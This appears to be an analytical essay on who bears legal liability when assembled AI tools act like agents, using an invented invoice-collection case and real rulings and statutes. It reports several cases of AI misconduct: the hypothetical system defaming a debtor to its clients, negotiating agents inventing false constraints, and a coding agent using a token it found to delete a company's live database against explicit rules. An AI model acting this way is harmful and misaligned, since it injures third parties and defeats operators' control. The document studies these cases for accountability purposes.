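# Who is accountable when assembled software tools pursue goals that nobody designed

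## How ordinary software parts come to act like an agent

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek train these models and sell access to them, and other businesses connect them to calendars, databases and email. Legal definitions vary, but an AI agent is usually understood as a system of this kind that works towards an outcome over many steps with little supervision. Most agents are built deliberately. But people also connect models to ordinary tools one at a time, for routine purposes, and the combined system can end up working towards a result that nobody designed it to reach.

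An assembled system is a set of models, tools and services from separate suppliers that someone has connected to work together. If one does harm, it is not obvious whether the business that connected the parts should answer for it, or the company that trained the model, the firms that sold the tools, all of them together, or nobody. Any answer depends on how the parts come to act as one.

### From a single reply to a loop

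On its own, a language model only takes a piece of text, the prompt, and returns a continuation. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, calls the model stateless, meaning that it samples a new answer on every call and keeps nothing except what the caller puts back into the next prompt. Someone who asks for a letter on Monday and wants it improved on Tuesday has to paste Monday's letter into the new prompt. The model also cannot send the letter, because it can only return text.

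The scaffold, which many engineers call a "harness", is the ordinary code around a model that builds its prompts and carries out the actions it requests. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual cycle. A goal arrives as text. The scaffold writes a prompt containing the goal, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns some reasoning and a request for an action, such as a web search. The scaffold reads the request, runs the search and adds the result to the record. It then calls the model again with the longer record, and the cycle repeats until a stopping rule ends the run. Settings in the scaffold, outside the model, determine which tools exist, how often to retry and what counts as finished.

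Repeated calls to a model, on their own, produce similar answers with some random variation. Stored notes let a later call take account of an earlier one, so repetition can become a search for something better. Permission to act lets the model's output have effects, since the words "send this to the customer" do nothing until some code reads them and sends the message. Feedback then gives the model the results of its last action before it produces the next. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, treats this closed loop as what separates an agent from a single model call and from a fixed automation script, which carries on regardless of the results. The survey represents a model-based agent as a pair, ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H is the harness.

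*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) arrives at a similar list by considering what a system loses when each element is removed. Without the loop, the system answers once and stops. Without tools, it cannot perceive or change anything outside its own text. Without a way to manage what goes into each prompt, old results pile up and bury the useful ones. The last element is control, meaning a limit, a check or a piece of fixed code that works whether or not the model follows its instructions. Without control, the system still acts, but nobody can contain it or tell whether it did what it reports.

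The last element, an independent check, can easily be left out of systems that grow by accident. De Macedo does not count a loop with tools and notes but no such check as a harness, and calls it a "demo without guarantee". But someone connecting parts for convenience has an immediate reason to add the other parts, because the loop and tools save effort and the notes improve the output, while a check saves no effort when it is first installed.

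### Why one model behaves differently in different scaffolds

A model's output depends on the text it receives, and the scaffold writes most of that text, so the scaffold should affect how the model behaves. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, group the differences into four kinds. The inputs change from a short question to a stream of emails, files and tool results in which nobody has marked the important part. The outputs change from words to actions. The interaction runs over many steps, each of which depends on the effects of earlier ones. The internal processing also changes, because the scaffold prompts the model to plan, break up a task or consult a memory. They add that once a developer sells access to a model, customers can put it into any number of scaffolds, most of which the developer neither wrote nor controls.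 This bears directly on who should answer for what the resulting system does.

Coding assistants vary widely in how much control they give the model. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares their source code, finds that Aider gives the model no tools, while SWE-agent gives it 35. The user controls the loop in Aider, whereas the model controls it in OpenHands, a third assistant.

Researchers can measure how much this matters in practice, and their results differ. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) ran four open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) through 156 cases each in a simulated bank, under five scaffolds. Huyut scored each case by checking the software's actions and messages against the bank's rules. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, got 82.1% of cases right when it had to search for the relevant rule, and 93.6% when a second copy of the same model reviewed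 each action and message before it went out. That moved it from last place among the four to first. Across all four models, adding a long, harmless customer history to the prompt raised violations from 9.6% to 11.1%. No scaffold fixed the models' mistakes in counting days, presumably because the reviewing copy miscounted too.

For another model in the same experiment, deepseek-v4.1-flash, the five scaffolds made no detectable difference. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the developer's technical paper, similarly reports that the model's abilities carry over well between scaffolds, and credits training on a wide variety of tools and formats. If that explanation is right, developers can train away some of a model's sensitivity to its scaffold. Huyut also cites a study of six models by Gringras in which the scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in measured safety. The bank experiment's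 own test of whether scaffold effects differ between models fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

By contrast, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a result in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33% on a set of programming tasks under a set-up that did little to draw out its abilities and 62.2% under one that did a lot. The choice of task probably explains part of the variation in results. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings of the same models on the same tasks agreed across different scaffolds. Agreement ranged from 0.151 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, with wide margins of error.

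So the average effect is often small, but the effect for a particular model in a particular scaffold can be large, and knowing the model is not enough to tell which. Averages offer limited reassurance because harm always comes from a particular combination. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* points out that a badly fitted scaffold can hide what a model is able to do, so a trivial-looking repair can release a good deal of ability at once. Someone who makes a small change to the wiring may therefore change the system's behaviour a great deal.

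### The invoice system

Nothing in the following invented case resembles an agent. A small wholesaler sells on credit, and some customers pay late. An employee in the accounts office pastes an overdue invoice into a language model and asks for "the message most likely to get this invoice paid". The model returns a polite reminder. The employee reads it, changes a word and sends it.

The drafts become repetitive, so a few weeks later a colleague adds a notes file. It records each draft and whether the customer paid, and it is included in the next prompt with an instruction not to repeat what failed. Another colleague tires of starting the job by hand and sets a scheduler to rerun it each morning for every unpaid invoice. Later, a third colleague adds a connector that sends the messages directly from the company's address. The model, the notes service, the scheduler and the connector come from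 four suppliers, and each works as its supplier promised.

The arrangement works well for most customers, but one debtor ignores the friendly reminder, the firm reminder and the one that mentions interest. Every morning the scheduler detects that the invoice is still unpaid, and the model receives notes on what has failed and the same prompt for the message most likely to get the invoice paid. The model can search the web, as many such services can, and one morning it looks up the debtor's clients and drafts a letter to them falsely accusing the debtor of fraud. The connector sends the letter, clients leave, and the debtor loses €500,000.

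No one at the wholesaler designed a debt collector, but the software has all the features one would expect of one, in different places. The goal is in one sentence of a prompt, written by an employee who wanted help with a letter. The model does the planning. Knowledge of the situation comes from the notes and invoice records, persistence from the scheduler, and the power to affect anyone from the connector. This is decomposed agency, in which the features of an agent are spread over several parts, none of which need be an agent. Human institutions have worked like this for centuries. A company's board plans, its staff carry out the plans, and its purpose is a clause in a founding document.

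Removing parts one at a time shows how much depends on their combination. Without the notes, the system would send roughly the same reminder every morning. Without the scheduler, the drafting would stop whenever the staff lost interest. Without the connector, someone would have had to decide whether to send the letter to the clients. With a form letter in place of the model, the wholesaler's system would be an ordinary mail-merge program.

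*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) notes that some AI systems combine components that are not agents, trained in separate phases with different goals, into a whole that does pursue a goal. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, goes further and argues that developers underestimate both the abilities and the risks of such systems because they study models one at a time. The paper deals mostly with groups of agents talking to one another, but its criticism applies just as well to a model combined with three office tools.

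The gradual growth matters as much as the result. The online essay *Tools want to become agents* argued that a sufficiently clever planning program would recommend turning itself into an agent, because that would be the best available plan for almost any goal. A commenter worried instead about how to stop people from doing the converting themselves when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". The invoice system came to act like an agent in this second way, through changes made by a few helpful colleagues rather than any plan by the model.

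### A test for goal-directed behaviour

Behaviour is goal-directed when a system keeps working towards an outcome and changes its method if something blocks the first one. We can test for this by blocking one method and seeing whether the system finds another.

The test dates from 1890, when the psychologist William James compared iron filings with Romeo in *The Principles of Psychology*. Filings fly towards a magnet, but if someone covers it with a card, they press against the card forever and never travel round its edge. Romeo, with a wall between him and Juliet, climbs the wall. The filings follow a fixed path, and whether it leads to the magnet is a matter of chance, whereas Romeo has a fixed end and can change his path without limit. James took this flexibility as the mark of a mind. The behavioural part of the test doesn't depend on that conclusion, so we can observe that the invoice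 system worked around an obstacle without settling whether it has a mind.

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its way of acting if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it is not an agent because it would not adapt to a wider pipe. A thermostat alone is not an agent either, because it would keep switching the heater on in the cold even if an engineer had rewired the heater to cool the room. But the thermostat's purpose comes from its designers, who would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues allow that the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent.

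At least some of the invoice system's purpose was not borrowed in that way, because nobody designed the whole system and it adapted while it was running. Its capacity to pass the test came from the assembled parts together. The model's trained parameters never changed, but the notes did, so each morning's prompt included the fact that the previous day's approach had failed.

Miehling and colleagues set out three conditions for what they call functional agency: the system generates actions towards an objective, it represents how actions lead to outcomes, and it adapts when that relationship changes. They place real systems along a scale. A thermostat reacts to temperature but doesn't represent outcomes or adapt. A language model by itself has learned which responses tend to go with which prompts, and adapts only to what is in the conversation. A human can imagine how things might have gone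 otherwise and abandon a whole strategy. A mail program that tries a backup server when the main one is down would sit low on such a scale. It changes its means, but its programmer listed the second route in advance. Nobody listed the letter to the clients, and that is probably the difference that matters for blame.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that there are no exact criteria for goal-directedness, and that a goal need not lie entirely inside the system, since the surroundings partly define it. One observer could say that the invoice system pursued payment, and another that it produced a series of plausible letters. This is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what a system really wants. It is a weaker objection to a test in which observers specify the outcome (payment) and the obstacle (ignored reminders) before watching what the system does.

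### Two pricing programs and a book about flies

People can easily mistake persistent behavior for purposeful behavior, as a case from 2011 shows. A researcher in biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. The next day, both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million. Eisen worked out why by watching the page, as he describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

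Each rule makes sense in isolation. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. Bordeebook, on Eisen's guess, did not own the book and needed a margin to buy the other copy if an order came in. Together, the rules form a loop. If bordeebook's price is p, profnath moves to 0.9983p, and bordeebook then moves to 1.270589 × 0.9983p, or about 1.268p. Each round raises the price by about 27%, so after n rounds it is p × 1.268ⁿ. At that rate, about 51 rounds would take a book from $135 to the peak of $23,698,655.93.

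The price peaked on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97. Anderson (2011) found in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* that the price was back up to $237.19 by 23 April.

That is persistent, but it fails the test. If Amazon had capped the price of any book at $1,000, both programs would have stayed at the cap, because neither had another way to raise prices. When profnath's price dropped to $106.23, neither program acted to restore it; the other program multiplied the new number as it had multiplied the old one. The price rose only because the product of the two multipliers was above 1. Had profnath's rule undercut its rival by 22% instead of 0.17%, the product would have been below 1, and the same loop would have pushed the price towards zero.

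With both the pricing programs and the invoice system, people adopted sensible parts, and the trouble lay in the combination. The Amazon case had no assembler, meaning a person or business that connected the parts, since the two sellers just listed the same book on the same website. A combination can misbehave without pursuing a goal. If its behaviour is goal-directed, though, blocking one bad route may only lead to the next, which makes the harm harder to list in advance and harder to stop with a single fix.

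### Accountability, responsibility and liability

In everyday talk about who is to blame, people confuse accountability, moral responsibility and legal liability. Accountability means having to explain what happened and make up for the damage. Moral responsibility means deserving blame, which normally requires that a person had enough knowledge and control to have acted better. Legal liability means that a court can order someone to pay. Often only some of these apply. A haulage firm that trained its driver well still has to pay when the driver is careless, though few people would think the firm morally at fault. The wholesaler might owe the ruined debtor an honest account of the invoice system even if no court would make it pay anything.

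Lawyers have several ways of attaching liability to someone:

- **Negligence** is liability for harm that a person causes by failing to take reasonable care, such as connecting a drafting tool to live email without reading what it sends.
- **Strict liability** is liability for harm whether or not the person took reasonable care.
- **Vicarious liability** is liability for the wrong of someone who acts on one's behalf, as an employer answers for an employee.
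- **Joint and several liability** means that the victim can make any one of the responsible parties pay the whole loss, and that party must then recover shares from the others.

In the invoice system, the wholesaler is both the assembler and the operator, meaning the business that runs the assembled system (the EU AI Act calls this a "deployer"). The model developer trained the model, and the tool suppliers provided the notes service, the scheduler and the connector. In another case, the assembler might be an outside consultant rather than the operator.

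The many hands problem underlies all of these rules. It is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for a result to which many people contributed. In the wholesaler's case, the debtor lost €500,000, but everyone involved can give an honest and fairly good account of their part. The employee who wrote the prompt wanted drafts and read each one before sending it. The colleague with the notes file was trying to make the letters less tedious. Whoever set up the scheduler saw a system that produced drafts for people to check, and whoever added the connector saw one that had produced acceptable letters for months. The model developer knew that its product sometimes makes false statements but had never heard of this debtor, and the tool suppliers sold tools that worked.

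The changes came weeks apart, so it may be hard to establish who did what. Better records would help with that, but they would not solve the harder problem, which is that no single contribution may be bad enough to count as a fault. This is an obstacle for a negligence claim, which requires showing that somebody was careless. Strict liability does not require carelessness, but someone must still decide which party bears the loss. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong, but only once a wrong has been established. Joint and several liability spares the injured party from having to divide the loss, and leaves the responsible parties to dispute their shares among themselves.

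## The view that whoever assembled or runs the system should answer

The debtor's lawyer would probably start with the wholesaler. Its name is on the letter, its staff connected the parts, and it would have kept the money if the letter had worked. Many lawyers and officials think that whoever assembled or runs such a system should usually pay for the harm it does. They regard the system as an instrument, like a delivery van, and the law has long held people responsible for harm they do with instruments. They give little weight to its ability to change its methods, because people chose to connect it and leave it running.

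American lawyers took this position on software well before the first commercial language models. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even if it malfunctions in a way neither its designer nor its user expected.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, applied the same idea to AI agents at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, writes that Ferguson wanted no new legislation unless existing consumer protection and product liability law proved inadequate. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, reports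 that he also promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson said that when companies had blamed a system for escaping human control, the audit trails later showed it following instructions.

Ferguson left it unclear who the "someone" is. Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, notes that Reuters took Ferguson to mean the developers of agents, but argues that his logic applies to whoever gave the instruction, often a team inside the business that uses the agent. Ferguson's record gives this argument some support. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews, because he objected to treating a tool as illegal merely because someone might use it for fraud.

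The invoice system's log would fit his account only loosely. It would show that an employee asked for the message most likely to get an invoice paid and that a model supplied one. The tool followed its instructions in that sense, but nobody instructed it to accuse anyone of fraud. Also, as Brinsa points out, Ferguson's remarks only state a regulator's intention, so a claimant would still need a legal basis for suing the wholesaler.

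### How existing law reaches the assembler

**Negligence** is the most obvious route. The debtor would have to show that the wholesaler owed it a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable business, and so caused the loss. The complaint would be about set-up and supervision, because staff let the connector write to any address and nobody read the outgoing letters or asked why one debtor had received so many. A manager could have noticed these failures without knowing how a language model works.

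The debtor lost only money, and courts in many countries are reluctant to compensate purely financial loss in negligence, with or without AI. The debtor might do better to sue over the false accusation itself. English libel law does not require a claimant to prove that the publisher was careless, though American courts usually require at least negligence, even when the claimant is a private person. A different harm from the same system, such as a wrongly cancelled order, would lead to a different claim, so the "existing law" that applies depends on the harm and the country.

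Under vicarious liability, an employer answers for an employee's wrongs only if they fall within the scope of the job. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that courts can treat software in much the same way, with the system prompt (the standing instructions a business gives a model) as the job description. A narrow prompt would define a narrow job, but a business that told the system to get invoices paid by whatever message works best would define a broad one and bear the risk of how the system used its discretion.

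The comparison with an employer's liability for its staff has two weak points. First, an employer is liable only if the employee committed a wrong, and a program cannot be careless in the legal sense because it owes nobody a duty. A court would have to ask whether the letter would have been wrongful if a person had sent it. Second, businesses are not usually liable for the wrongs of independent contractors, and a model that a wholesaler rents by the month and can neither retrain nor inspect looks in some ways more like a contractor than an employee.

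Both problems disappear if the claimant relies on what the people involved did. The colleague who added the connector is an actual employee, so the wholesaler answers for that colleague's carelessness under ordinary employment law, with no analogy needed.

Attribution treats the machine's act as the user's own, so it doesn't need the comparison with employees. Gervais and Nay point out that contract law already does this. Two American statutes, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and the E-SIGN Act, recognise contracts that "electronic agents" make without any person reviewing the deal. The user consents by deciding to deploy the program. If the same reasoning applied to letters, the law would treat the wholesaler as having accused the debtor of fraud, just as if a director had signed the letter.

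### Intent without a mind

Some legal wrongs require intent or knowledge, which seems to be a problem for the instrument view because the wholesaler did not intend the letter and the software arguably cannot intend anything. Gervais and Nay reply that legal intent has never described a person's inner state. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, an American case from 1954, a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later claimed he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to think he meant it. Courts also convict companies of crimes by combining what various employees knew, although companies have no minds.

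Gervais and Nay describe intent as a device that courts use to decide when a promise binds, how much blame someone deserves and which risks call for extra care. They divide the problem into three layers. Status concerns whether an AI system is a legal person, and they think it should not be. Attribution concerns whose act the system's behaviour counts as. Governance covers liability rules, regulation and insurance. On their account, many arguments about machine minds belong to the status layer, so a court need not settle them before deciding attribution.

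One proposal uses five factors to decide when to treat a system's behaviour as intentional for a particular legal purpose: how much it acts on its own initiative, whether it persists towards a goal, whether its design encourages people to rely on it, how hard it is to explain, and how sensitive the setting is. A system could meet the threshold for a civil claim but not for a criminal charge.

Two experiments support the persistence factor. In one, an agent had to build a small web server while the researchers introduced missing software, file permission errors, port conflicts and corrupted settings. Across 50 trials, the agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal and rarely repeated a failed command. In the other, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times and reached agreement every time. They invented budget limits and cost constraints that were not in their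 instructions.

The server experiment is weak evidence about accidental assemblies, since the researchers built an agent on purpose and gave it a clear task. The negotiations are closer to the wholesaler's case, because nobody told those agents to deceive and they did so anyway once they had a commercial goal. Gervais and Nay infer that businesses will find it harder to plead ignorance as such findings accumulate. That seems fair for a bank with a technology department, but less fair for three people in an accounts office.

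Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, reaches a similarly conservative conclusion through economics. He criticises what he calls technological exceptionalism, the assumption that AI is so unlike earlier technology that old rules must fail. Proving that an AI system caused a particular harm is often hard, but so is proving that a doctor's mistake caused a patient's decline, and courts have developed ways of handling that. Herbosch wants targeted refinements, mainly for very complex or opaque systems and for systems that mostly benefit people who don't pay for them. In the second case, a business that must pay in full for every accident but receives only part of the benefit may give up a system that does more good than harm.

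He also separates people who chose to rely on an AI agent from those who had no say. A passenger in a self-driving car has accepted some risk, while a hospital patient may not know that software helped choose the treatment. The debtor is more like the patient, because it did not pick the wholesaler's software and could not switch it off. This strengthens its claim against the wholesaler, which had that control.

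Neither work places all the responsibility on the assembler. Gervais and Nay would divide it among developers, deployers, users and "integrators" (who fit systems into a workflow) according to what each controls, but they give no method for working out the shares.

### What California's AB 316 takes away

California has made part of this view law. Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants in civil cases who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. In a Californian court, neither the wholesaler, which used the model, nor the model's developer could defend itself by saying that the model wrote the letter on its own.

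The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that two technology industry groups, Chamber of Progress and TechNet, opposed the bill, calling it premature and warning that it would stifle innovation and increase liability. Supporters described the bill as a clarification. In a letter to the governor, the University of San Diego (2025) argued that injured people would have no recourse if companies could blame a machine, and that even the bill's opponents agreed with the principle.

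The law is narrower than that exchange might imply. It removes a defence without creating a new ground for suing anyone, so the debtor must still prove its case. GovBuddy's *AB 316*, a copy of the official text, also shows that defendants can still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the comparative fault of any other person or entity.

The exception for foreseeability may let a wholesaler bring back part of the barred argument that "the system did it on its own". The wholesaler can argue instead that nobody could have foreseen what the system would do, and much of the same evidence would support both claims. But the second claim concerns the wholesaler's knowledge, so the debtor can answer it with evidence of warnings, earlier odd letters or a lack of testing.

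The exception for comparative fault matters most when several companies' systems interact. AB 316 stops companies from blaming the machine but lets them blame each other. The wholesaler can blame the model developer, and the developer can blame the wholesaler's prompt and connector. The statute does not rank their responsibility or require any one of them to pay first.

Its definition of AI covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs, which describes the language model but probably not a scheduler that runs a job every morning. If a court considered each part separately, the scheduler's supplier might not have "developed" any AI, and the bar would not apply to it. If the court treated the whole assembly as the AI, the wholesaler would look more like its developer than its user.

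### Three rulings on whose act it was

A small Canadian case is the plainest example of the instrument view. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It told him he could book at full price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the site ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

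In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada suggested to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission. It reasoned that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one page over another. It found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

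The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada offered little evidence about how the chatbot worked or who had supplied it. The tribunal therefore had no need to divide the blame between companies. Moffatt was also a customer whom the airline had invited to rely on its site, while the letter targeting the wholesaler's debtor went to other people.

In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case that Gervais and Nay discuss, an American appeals court attributed a program's choice to the company that ran it. TikTok's recommendation program had shown a child a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint, and the child died. A federal statute generally protects websites from claims over material that their users post. The court held that selecting the video for that child was TikTok's own expressive act, so the protection did not apply. It did not suggest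 that the program itself might be accountable. Because TikTok had both built and run the program, the court did not have to choose between an operator and a supplier.

*Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, deals with the harder question of knowledge. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 it made a mistake while updating its systems, and its own trading program stopped posting orders, which left the market nearly empty. The exchange then automatically began buying ether to close some customers' positions. B2C2, a trading firm, had a program that offered ether at a fallback price of 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the going rate, when it lacked market data. The exchange's software accepted that price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

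Quoine argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 must have known that no one would willingly pay such a price. But programs had made the trades with no person involved at the time. Four of the five judges held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from when he wrote the program until the trades went through. The programs were deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produced the same outputs, so their actions followed from what their programmer had decided beforehand. B2C2's programmer had set the fallback price as a precaution and had not expected anyone to trade at it by mistake. Quoine had therefore broken its contract by reversing the trades. The fifth judge, Lord Mance, would have asked what an honest trader would have thought on discovering the trades, and he considered the mistake obvious.

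*Quoine* supports the idea that a program's conduct should be attributed to a person, but it shows why this doesn't always help the party that lost money. The court looked for a human state of mind and found an innocent one, so B2C2 won. If a claim against the wholesaler required knowledge, the wholesaler could use the same reasoning, since the employee who wrote the prompt knew nothing about any letter to clients. The majority's approach also fits a language model badly, because the model may give different answers to the same prompt, and part of each prompt comes from notes that no employee wrote. Lord Mance's question would suit the invoice system better, because anyone who opened the letter would have seen at once that something was wrong.

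### Small assemblers, unaware assemblers and parts that nobody chose

The wholesaler is small, and €500,000 could be more than it owns. Critics can fairly say that the model developer is far richer and knows far more about the model. Supporters of assembler liability reply that negligence law has never excused small businesses. A haulier with one van owes other drivers the same care as a haulier with a thousand, and must insure the van. The wholesaler could also have easily prevented the letter by limiting the connector to the debtor's own address. These are good reasons why the wholesaler ought to pay, but they do not ensure that the debtor receives the money. Gervais and Nay accept that proving carelessness will often be unrealistic with opaque systems, and mention compulsory insurance and pooled compensation funds. Supporters who adopt these measures are borrowing from strict liability,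 which others would rather place on the developer.

The usual argument is that an assembler can be accountable even if it did not know it had built an agent. A person who stores petrol beside a heater is careless even if they have never heard the phrase "fire hazard". The wholesaler knew that letters went out each morning under its name and that nobody read them, and those were the facts that mattered. This argument works well for risks that follow directly from how the tools were connected, such as a wrong amount or a letter to the wrong address. It is less convincing for a false accusation of fraud, since staff had seen months of polite reminders. How specific a harm must be before the law counts it as foreseeable is a separate question.

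Responsibility is harder to assign when the system picks its own parts. Some agents can search a directory of tools while they are running, or write a short program to do something that no installed tool can do, so the assembler may never have heard of the part that did the damage. Gervais and Nay would answer that whoever grants this discretion accepts the risk, just as an employer who lets a manager choose the subcontractors cannot complain that it did not choose them itself.

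Brinsa describes an incident at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, a coding agent working in a test environment ran into a problem with a credential. It found a different access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, which destroyed the company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it, which is hard to reconcile with Ferguson's claim that agents turn out to have followed their instructions. Brinsa concludes that the damage a system can do usually depends more on its access than on its instructions, and PocketOS had left the token where the agent could find it.

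The view is stronger if it bases accountability on the access assemblers gave the system rather than the instructions they gave it, because they control access even when they cannot predict behaviour. But this test covers only what the assembler controls. If an agent calls an outside service that runs its own agent, the second agent operates in another company's system, with permissions that the assembler did not set and may not be able to see.

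Criminal law leaves a wider gap. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without permission. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that such laws are poorly equipped to deal with agents, although he agreed that agents do not act independently of their creators. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, as warning that when agents do what would be a crime for a human, "no one could be liable under current law".

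Gervais and Nay would look for recklessness, the conscious disregard of a serious risk, by asking what the people who deployed the system knew at the time. That test could apply to a company that ignored repeated warnings, but not to the wholesaler, which had received none. The claim that existing law covers the assembler is therefore fairly strong for compensation and much weaker for punishment.

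### The verdict on the invoice system

Supporters of this view would make the wholesaler compensate the debtor. The wholesaler wrote the instruction, connected the parts, let letters go out unread and stood to gain from every invoice the system collected. The debtor does not have to show which of the colleagues was most at fault, because the wholesaler answers for all of them, and its failure to put anyone in charge of the system may itself be negligent. If the wholesaler thinks the model was defective, it can pursue the developer afterwards at its own expense, as far as their contract allows.

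The view is clearest when one business assembles the system, runs it and profits from it. If an outside consultant had instead connected the parts and handed them over, the consultant would have understood how they fit together but never seen the letters, while the wholesaler would have had daily access to the letters without understanding the system. Under Ferguson's test, the wholesaler would be accountable because it gave the instruction. Under a test based on access, the consultant would be at least partly accountable for installing a connector that could write to anyone.

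## The view that the model developer should answer even without fault

The debtor could win its case against the wholesaler and still go unpaid, whereas the company that trained the model could probably afford the €500,000. But in an ordinary negligence claim, the debtor would have to prove that the developer was careless, and the developer holds most of the evidence. Some lawyers, campaigners and members of Congress want to drop that requirement, so that developers pay for the harm their models cause even if they took every reasonable precaution.

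### The case against the developer

The wholesaler's staff supplied a sentence of instructions, a notes file and a daily schedule. The ability to look up a debtor's clients and write them a convincing accusation came from the model's training, and the developer sells the same ability to every other customer. If the model tends to turn to falsehoods when honest methods fail, that tendency may appear in thousands of scaffolds. Only the developer is in a position to notice such a pattern, because each assembler sees only its own system.

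The developer also holds most of the evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a campaign paper from a non-profit that works on AI risk, argues that outsiders cannot prove negligence when the choices about design, training and safety are all made inside a few laboratories. It adds that developers use contracts to shift liability onto smaller businesses that have little ability to test or repair the model. If the wholesaler signed such a contract, it might recover very little from the developer.

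A large developer can also spread the cost. If it had a million paying customers, it could cover the debtor's loss by charging each of them 50 cents. The wholesaler would have to pay the whole sum itself.

Supporters sometimes add that the developer is the party a victim can find. That is only partly true here, because the letter carried the wholesaler's name and the debtor might not learn which model wrote it until after suing. The argument is stronger when an agent damages strangers' computers and nobody can tell who was running it, if investigators can identify the model. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks the leading laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contributed to the harm (Axios, *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*).

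### How strict liability for dangerous activities works

Since the nineteenth century, courts have made people pay for some kinds of harm even when they were not at fault. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's reservoir burst through disused shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had hired competent contractors and knew nothing about the shafts, but the House of Lords made him pay. American courts later applied similar reasoning to blasting and to storing explosives.

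Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, another American Law Institute summary, an activity is "abnormally dangerous" if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Driving kills many people, but almost everybody does it, so drivers are liable only for carelessness.

If an activity meets the test, the claimant has to prove only that it caused the harm and that the harm was of the kind that makes the activity dangerous. Someone hurt when a lorry carrying dynamite explodes does not need to show that the driver made a mistake, but someone run over by the same lorry does, because the risk of being run over does not come from the dynamite.

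Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would put the most advanced AI in this class. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, due to appear in the *Oregon Law Review* in 2027, he argues that even a careful developer leaves a serious risk in place, because developers cannot fully predict what their strongest models will do or reliably make them behave as intended. Weil also wants punitive damages, meaning payments beyond the victim's loss. A disaster could cost more than a developer owns, and ordinary compensation gives the developer no reason to worry about the part it could never pay. Courts would therefore add punitive damages for that uncovered risk when a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been far worse.

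The common-usage part of the test depends on how a court describes the activity. Millions of people use language models every day, but only a few companies train the most powerful ones. Weil's argument therefore needs courts to treat training and release as the relevant activity.

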